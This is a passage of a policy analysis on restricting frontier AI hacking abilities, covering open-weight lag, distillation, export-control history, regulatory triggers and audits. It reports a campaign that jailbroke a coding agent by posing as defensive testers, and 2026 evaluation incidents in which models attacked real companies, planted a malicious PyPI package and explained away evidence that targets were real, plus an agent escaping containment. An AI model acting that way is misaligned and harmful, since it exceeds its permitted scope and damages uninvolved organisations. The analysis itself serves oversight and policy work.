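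Narrowing the check helps more here than making it ten times as accurate, even if some adversaries learn to disguise what they want. This is the main argument for graded access rather than a shutdown.

The 200 people whom the narrow check refuses are mostly security engineers and others with a professional need, so each refusal probably does more damage than turning away a casual user. Of the ten adversaries, the one who passes the check and the six who find a substitute are likely to be the most skilled. Stopping the other three therefore probably prevents less than three-tenths of the harm, unless the model would have turned those amateurs into capable attackers.

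### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The number of adversaries who succeed elsewhere depends on what else is available. Once an open-weight model can do the same things as a restricted hosted model, the restriction loses most of its value.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in general ability on 3 December 2026. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight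 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 64 days matter more than the 93 for deciding how long a restriction can hold, because they are how long the closed model had no open-weight equal. This figure varies a good deal between models. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

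The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by combining scores from cybersecurity tests into one index and finding when closed models had been at the level of the best open one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

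Part of the difference between the three-month and six-month lags comes from the end date used. Epoch AI counted up to October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. If we count to the release date, as Raschka's 64-day figure does, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to five months.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, got a similar result on its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 separate problems, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate problems as closed models from four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.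 The gap seems to have stopped narrowing for now. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model published in November did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, a gap of five months.

Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, knowingly or not, so the private ones are probably a better guide to the capabilities an attacker would get.

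A planner could reasonably assume that a limit on a model's hacking abilities will hold for four to seven months if the limit starts on the day the closed model comes out. Each week of delay shortens that period by a week. The estimate also depends on open-weight developers continuing to publish their best work and to catch up in the same way.

### Distillation and the dispute over its importance

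To distil a model, a developer sends it many requests, stores the answers, including the reasoning steps if they are available, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a small, cheap version of its own large model. American providers forbid customers in their terms from using distillation to build competing models.

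In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say the companies used premium subscriptions shared by whole teams and proxies, known as "transfer stations", that disguise where a request comes from, and that software switched to another path when a provider blocked one. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to a Fudan University memo (2026).

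If the charges are right, geographic restrictions on American models constrained ordinary Chinese users, while the companies best able to build rival models got around them. Ordinary users also had alternatives. The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025) reports that when OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, programmers there turned to open models, then mostly Meta's.

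Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. The agencies call it the "core" of the companies' strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Reuters also quoted an unnamed US official who considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. *Two Loops* (Luong,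 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, attributes much of the progress to China's open ecosystem, in which developers publish their models, others adapt them, and the improvements spread. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

There is strong evidence that distillation happens but weaker evidence that it explains most of the catching up, and some details in the agencies' account don't fit well with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek gathered data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. OpenAI and Anthropic released these in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out, although later versions of V3 may account for part of the list. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.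 Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was offline from 12 June until about the end of the month, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had less than three weeks to collect the answers. That might be enough to improve a model in post-training, but hardly enough to create most of its abilities.

If distillation is the main reason open-weight models keep up, denying these companies access should lengthen the open-weight lag, and a restriction would provide more time than the current figures suggest. If distillation is one factor among several, the lag will change little. The lags of the next few generations of models will be better evidence of which explanation is right than statements from either government.

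Measures against distillation also face the screening problem. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A legitimate firm with a large job to run would look much the same. If a provider wrongly suspects such a firm, the firm gets worse answers without knowing, which is harder to appeal than a refusal.

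### A state-sponsored campaign in 2025

A serious adversary chose a hosted model for the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a coding agent did most of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski, relaying Anthropic's account, write that the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In that account, the operators built software that divided the operation among instances of the agent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then searched networks for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. The targets were technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies.

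The group got access even though Anthropic didn't offer its service in China and had trained the model to refuse such work. Users who claim to be testing defences are also the hardest case for a narrow check, because many of them are telling the truth.

The group still met some obstacles. Anthropic could see the traffic because the model ran on machines it controlled, and it banned the accounts it identified. It could not have seen the traffic if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers. The operators presumably knew this and accepted the risk because the hosted model was better. That suggests that a lead of some months over open-weight models matters even to a state, and that monitoring how people use a hosted model can catch adversaries who have passed every earlier check. The model also slowed its users by overstating its findings and inventing results, so people had to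 verify them by hand. This is probably less of an obstacle with newer models.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreign adversaries. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 it quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore sold a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to the rest of the world. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

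Under US export controls, foreign banks and shoppers who bought American software got weak encryption, but anyone who wanted strong encryption to hide a crime could get it elsewhere. Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, under pressure from industry and after court rulings on whether it could restrict the publication of code.

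Servers and browsers kept supporting the weak "export-grade" ciphers after the rule ended so that they could work with old software, and most people forgot about them. In March 2015 Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues disclosed the FREAK attack, described in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the website offered an export-grade 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug. Breaking such a key took some hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates still allowed such keys.

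Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys. Many websites used the same large prime number for this method. After about a week of calculation on one common 512-bit prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in around a minute. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% were vulnerable. Both attacks could harm Americans, whose security the export rules were never meant to weaken, and both were possible long after Congress and the agencies had argued about the policy.

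This is the best historical support for the saying that rules bind only the law-abiding, but the parallel with AI is partial. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so foreign suppliers could catch up almost immediately. Matching a frontier model takes thousands of chips and, on current figures, several months. The provider of a hosted model can also restore its full abilities in a day, which wasn't possible with browsers installed on millions of computers. The parallel is closer for the software that restricted users maintain. If foreign engineers can't use the best model to find flaws in their code, the flaws stay in products that Americans also use, possibly for years after the restriction ends.

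The controls may have done some good. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended that the government relax them progressively but not eliminate them. Much of the evidence on how much they helped American intelligence was secret, so outsiders still can't weigh it properly.

### What a delay can buy

Taken literally, the saying is wrong about AI. Criminals can ignore a ban in an open-weight model's licence, but a provider's refusal to answer stops anyone who hasn't found a way round it, including people willing to break the law. In the screening example, refusals stopped 3 of the 10 adversaries. If those 3 are amateurs who would have carried out attacks that previously required an expert, stopping them may be worth 200 refusals, but it's much harder to argue that it is worth 10,000.

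Substitutes sometimes cost an attacker less money. AISI found that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 but not as far as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of both Opus models. An attacker whose substitute stalls early faces more failed attempts and needs skilled people to finish the job. This hinders amateurs most, because they don't have such people, and hinders states only a little.

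Delay is more useful when defenders use the time to repair software. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, which arrived, by their dating, about five months after the announcement. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued that it was no longer possible to restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. The argument was right about the direction but premature. At about that time, CAISI still judged GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so defenders still had some useful months to repair software.

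Even after a flaw is found and fixed, users remain exposed until they receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied this delay, known as the patch gap. They gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and built attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers thousands of hints, and defenders lose their head start if the updates reach users slowly.

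Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how long it lasts compared with how long repairs take. If defenders need one month to get access to a model, two to find and fix the worst flaws and one to distribute the updates, a six-month lead leaves them two months to spare. If the lead is only three months, attackers get the same ability a month before the repairs are finished. These figures are invented, but an authority proposing a restriction could estimate and publish the real ones.

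It would also have to make sure defenders can work during the delay. The June order took Mythos 5 away from people who would have used it to repair software, while open-weight developers could keep catching up.

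## What should set off a restriction

A restriction can hold for only a few months, and an authority that waits until a model is released to debate its criteria loses part of that time. It can avoid the delay by choosing a trigger in advance, meaning a measurable fact that brings the restriction into force. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the size or spending of its developer, and incidents.

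| Trigger | When an authority can know | How a developer can game it | What it wrongly includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Stay just under the line, or leave some computing out of the count | Ordinary models, as chips get cheaper | Small, efficient or distilled models |
| Abilities shown in tests | Once there is a model to test | Test weakly or not at all | Models that do well only in simplified exercises | Abilities the test failed to draw out |
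| Size or spending of the developer | From budgets, before training starts | Split the spending among several companies | Large companies with harmless models | Small companies with dangerous ones |
| Incidents | Afterwards, sometimes by months | Avoid looking, or call the event minor | Accidents with little connection to the model | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

### Computing power used in training

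EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Under *Article 52* of the law, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate other models itself. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Illinois has joined California and New York in using a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

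This trigger lets a regulator act before a dangerous model exists, because a developer can calculate the total number of operations in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

But the compute thresholds no longer cover only a handful of models. Epoch AI's list through mid-2025 identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it estimated that two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had passed 10^26. There is no equally careful count for late 2026. The closest available estimate is a projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which put about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier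 AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a model is over a computing threshold, so a regulator needs the developer's own records. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates the computing power from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold, but Epoch AI's method put it over the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25.

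Raising the threshold would deal with the growing number of models above it, but not with the deeper problem that training operations have become a weaker guide to ability. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

Compute thresholds become outdated partly because training methods keep improving. If efficiency triples each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett collected, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, and fewer than the EU threshold of 10^25 after three years. Distillation can produce a capable small model with even less compute.

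Developers have also shifted computing power from pre-training to later stages. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that when lawmakers first proposed these thresholds, pre-training took roughly 99% of the total. By 2025, industry observers estimated that post-training took 10 to 20%. The training count also excludes the computing power a model uses while answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before replying, and it did better the longer it ran. Within months the small o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although it probably fell below the 10^26 threshold.

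Even the count of training operations is open to dispute. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and lawmakers have to specify whether those operations count. A company close to the threshold will prefer the interpretation that keeps it below.

### Abilities shown in tests

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI to define frontier models by the abilities that make them dangerous, and to update the definition regularly. Such a definition is closer to the grounds for a restriction, which depend on the harm a system adds. It also covers small models that can do what large ones do.

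The drawback of basing restrictions on test results is that a system has to exist before anyone can test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties will probably appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They add that developers have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brings a restriction. Requiring the tests helps, but a company can still run them half-heartedly.

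Even an honest test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. An attacker may later supply what the testers left out.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of tries. Testers who run it ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no success, and could reasonably report that the model can't do it. A criminal group that runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. An authority should therefore set the trigger some way below the ability it fears, and ask how many attempts a reassuring result is based on.

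The lower bound applies only to the tested task. A high score can also exaggerate the real danger, because a model that defeats an undefended practice network may still fail against a company with working alarms.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by tying the rules to the developer. In their example, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a budget. The threshold would also exempt start-ups.

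The stronger argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A company may guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together. Proponents compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating drugs one by one makes more sense because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does next. If a company split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a regulatory threshold, courts and regulators already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one, and there are few enough frontier developers that the split would be obvious.

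The best reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan is that a company's size can help decide who should be watched, but not which model to restrict. A company's budget, large or small, is not evidence of whether its model can help with an attack. They concede that company-based rules may prove inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Open-weight models are only months behind in hacking, so this is no longer a remote possibility.

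Spending thresholds also become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, which alone would not have reached the $1 billion threshold. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or $1 billion about every nine days.

These objections only slightly weaken the proposal as a way of deciding who must keep records, run tests and report, but they are strong reasons not to use it alone to block a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves cautiously allow for extra rules where a model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, and California already uses a hybrid of operations and revenue.

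### The test-environment incidents of 2026

An incident provides evidence that no forecast can, but that evidence arrives late. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

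The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly and left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards because the exercises were meant to measure their underlying ability.

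In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. The package stayed there for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. Mythos 5 used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

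Anthropic at first called these events closer to an operational failure than a model failure. On 9 September it published a longer assessment that withdrew much of that reading and added a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

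The company was judging its own products, but its revised view was less favourable, and it has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent testing organisation. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

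Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular, after which Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Google confirmed a case on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it detected that the companies were real.

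Anthropic, Meta and Google reported eight incidents between them, but all came from tests by one contractor, so they are not independent signs that containment fails everywhere. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts them with the case at OpenAI, where an agent got online by itself through a previously unknown flaw. That case is much stronger evidence of what models can do against a barrier that people believed was closed.

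The episodes also show that an incident can easily fail to trigger a restriction. Irregular told the companies in late July, but Google confirmed the May break-ins only in September, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company had not thought public disclosure necessary. Severity is also uncertain. An international incident database has two AI-generated entries about Meta's case. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while its *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the same event as harm to property. A law that uses incidents as a trigger has to define them by facts, such as unauthorised entry to an outside system, and set a deadline for reporting.

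### Release, testing or training

The incidents most clearly support restrictions on testing. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. Checking that a test machine cannot reach the internet takes little effort, and would have prevented all eight incidents. It would not have been enough in a separate case that AISI reported, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests of that kind need a person or program that watches live and can stop the run. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that she was surprised the developers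 had not been doing this. A ban on dangerous tests would be a mistake, because those tests supply the evidence for every ability trigger.

The evidence for blocking release is weaker. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. This supports making safeguards a condition of release and being careful about who gets a version without them. But Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. A clean audit therefore gives only a lower bound on how badly a model may behave.

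Anthropic cites the incidents as a reason to pace frontier development across the industry, and OpenAI temporarily halted some of its own training. There is a good case for isolating training runs from the internet, since OpenAI's agents got out during training as well as testing. These events give weaker support for stopping training altogether. Anthropic could not find a single cause in how it had trained Mythos 5, and the tendency to explain away evidence had generally declined in its newer models. Justifying a halt requires a further argument, for example that abilities are growing faster than the means of containing them.

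### False alarms and missed dangers

Any trigger will sometimes lead to restrictions on a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one. Restricting a model makes sense when the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm the restriction would then avert, exceeds the cost of the restriction. If a restriction costs $50 million and would avert $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, the chance that the model is dangerous has to be above 5%.

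In a hypothetical example, 200 models pass a computing threshold and 4 of them are dangerous. Any one model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify restricting it just for passing the threshold. A test costing $1 million per model then flags 3 of the dangerous models and 10 of the harmless ones. A flagged model has a 3 in 13 chance of being dangerous, or 23%, which is more than enough to justify restricting it.

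| Policy | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models restricted | Net benefit if each danger would cost $1 billion | Net benefit if each would cost $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict all 200 | 4 | 196 | loss of $6 billion | $190 billion |
| Test all 200, restrict those flagged | 3 | 10 | about $2.2 billion | about $149 billion |

When the potential harm is smaller, it makes sense to use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict. When the potential harm is larger, letting a single dangerous model pass the test would be worse than restricting all the harmless ones. People who disagree about triggers often agree about how good the tests are but disagree about how much harm a missed model could do.

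Experience so far gives some support to those who worry about false alarms. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had suffered a cyber incident since Fable 5 came out. But the polls would miss most attacks on companies, and a few months without a detectable rise are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

A false alarm is also easier to correct than a miss. A provider can restore a hosted model that was shut down by mistake, but nobody can recall dangerous weights once they are published. An authority can therefore reasonably delay the publication of weights on weaker evidence than it would need to shut down a hosted service that people already depend on.

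## Audits and duties to disclose

Audits and duties to disclose are the mildest restrictions on frontier AI, and the easiest to justify when evidence is thin. They hurt users very little, because the developer can go on building and selling as long as it tells outsiders what it is doing or lets them check, whereas blocking a release or cutting off access hurts users whether or not the model is dangerous. Audits and disclosure can be enough when the main problem is that outsiders don't know how dangerous a system is, and when someone will correct a fault before it does lasting harm.

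### Disclosure, testing, audit and certification

Disclosure means that a developer publishes information, such as its safety policy or an incident report, and readers mostly have to take its word. A test measures what a model can do, such as how often it completes a simulated attack, but reveals little about how the company behaves. An audit compares both the model's capabilities and the company's behavior with a stated standard. Certification is a formal statement, usually valid for a limited time, that a company or product has met the standard. A certificate is convenient for buyers but doesn't show them how thorough the audit was.

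*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's claims, for example about how much computing power it used, and to judge its systems and practices against laws, industry norms and its own policies. The co-authors include Casper, Bommasani, Ball and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about much else in AI regulation, though not every co-author endorses every claim. Several other co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI and would gain business if audits became common.

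### The steps of an audit

An auditor needs a standard to check a developer against. If the developer's published policy promises that its filters stop at least 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, the auditor can use that promise as the standard and test whether the filters reach 99%, but cannot determine whether 99% is safe enough. That would take a standard from someone else, such as a regulator or an industry body.

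The auditor then decides which systems and parts of the company to examine. An accurate audit can mislead if it covers too little. For example, a company may control its public product well but run a riskier version for its own staff or for selected customers. It may also store the model's weights on insecure computers, where they could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

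An auditor needs access to a version of the model without filters to learn how dangerous it would be if they failed. Developers worry about leaks, so the auditor may have to work at the company's offices or on monitored machines. But the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its model to pass them. Anthropic and AISI have tried running tests inside protected hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, but so far only on small systems outside commercial use.

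When the auditor gathers evidence, the number of attempted attacks matters too. Filters that stop only 98% of attacks have a 13% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of stopping all of 300. The auditor also has to confirm that customers use the tested version, because a small change to a filter or a new tool can make a model much easier to misuse.

The finding states the auditor's conclusion, confidence and assumptions. The developer may correct factual errors before publication. If the developer refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. They also want a finding to expire automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks.

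The last step is a remedy. If the test shows that the filters stop only 95% of attempts, the developer can improve them and ask for a new test, but the auditor can't force it to.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks testing a model and one who spent three years inside the company might both report finding no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. In the table, each level includes the access of the levels above it, and the costs are very rough estimates.

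| Level | Time | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
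| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computers; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

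The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts it. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether staff follow its written rules, which can expose carelessness but probably not fraud. Only audits at the two highest levels try to detect deliberate deception. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

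Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if someone invested heavily.

The break-ins during testing in 2026 show why the level of an audit matters. A contractor's faulty set-up caused most of them, and an AAL-1 audit of a public product would not normally cover that set-up. An AAL-2 audit might have found the open internet connection, but only if the auditor had happened to examine the set-up. The contractor was itself an outside testing firm, so auditors who run dangerous tests need containment rules of their own.

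Time is a bigger obstacle to better audits than money. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. But an audit that takes months and has to finish before each release would delay the model as much as a licence would. Brundage and colleagues instead propose reviewing management and security once or twice a year, checking new models as they come out, and leaving fast-changing behaviour to automated monitoring.

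### A trial with factories in Gujarat

This access doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to report good news. The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions.

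Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one cost roughly 40,000 to carry out at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

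The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
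- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. When engineers also re-checked a sample of those plants, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Under the new system, false reports fell by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

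The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor's reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks.

The same conflict of interest arises in AI, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose another one next year. The remedy of a central pool also carries over, and a handful of rich companies could easily fund it. Re-checking may even be easier for AI, since a developer can store an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

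Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, but two honest AI auditors can reach different results because one thought of a better attack, so it is hard to pay them for accuracy. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and random assignment achieves little if only two or three firms are competent. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The trial is strong evidence that independent audits produce more accurate reports, but it doesn't show that more accurate reports would change a company's behaviour if nobody could punish it.

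### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states impose disclosure duties by law: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as versions of one template. All three use the 10^26 threshold and place the heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model.

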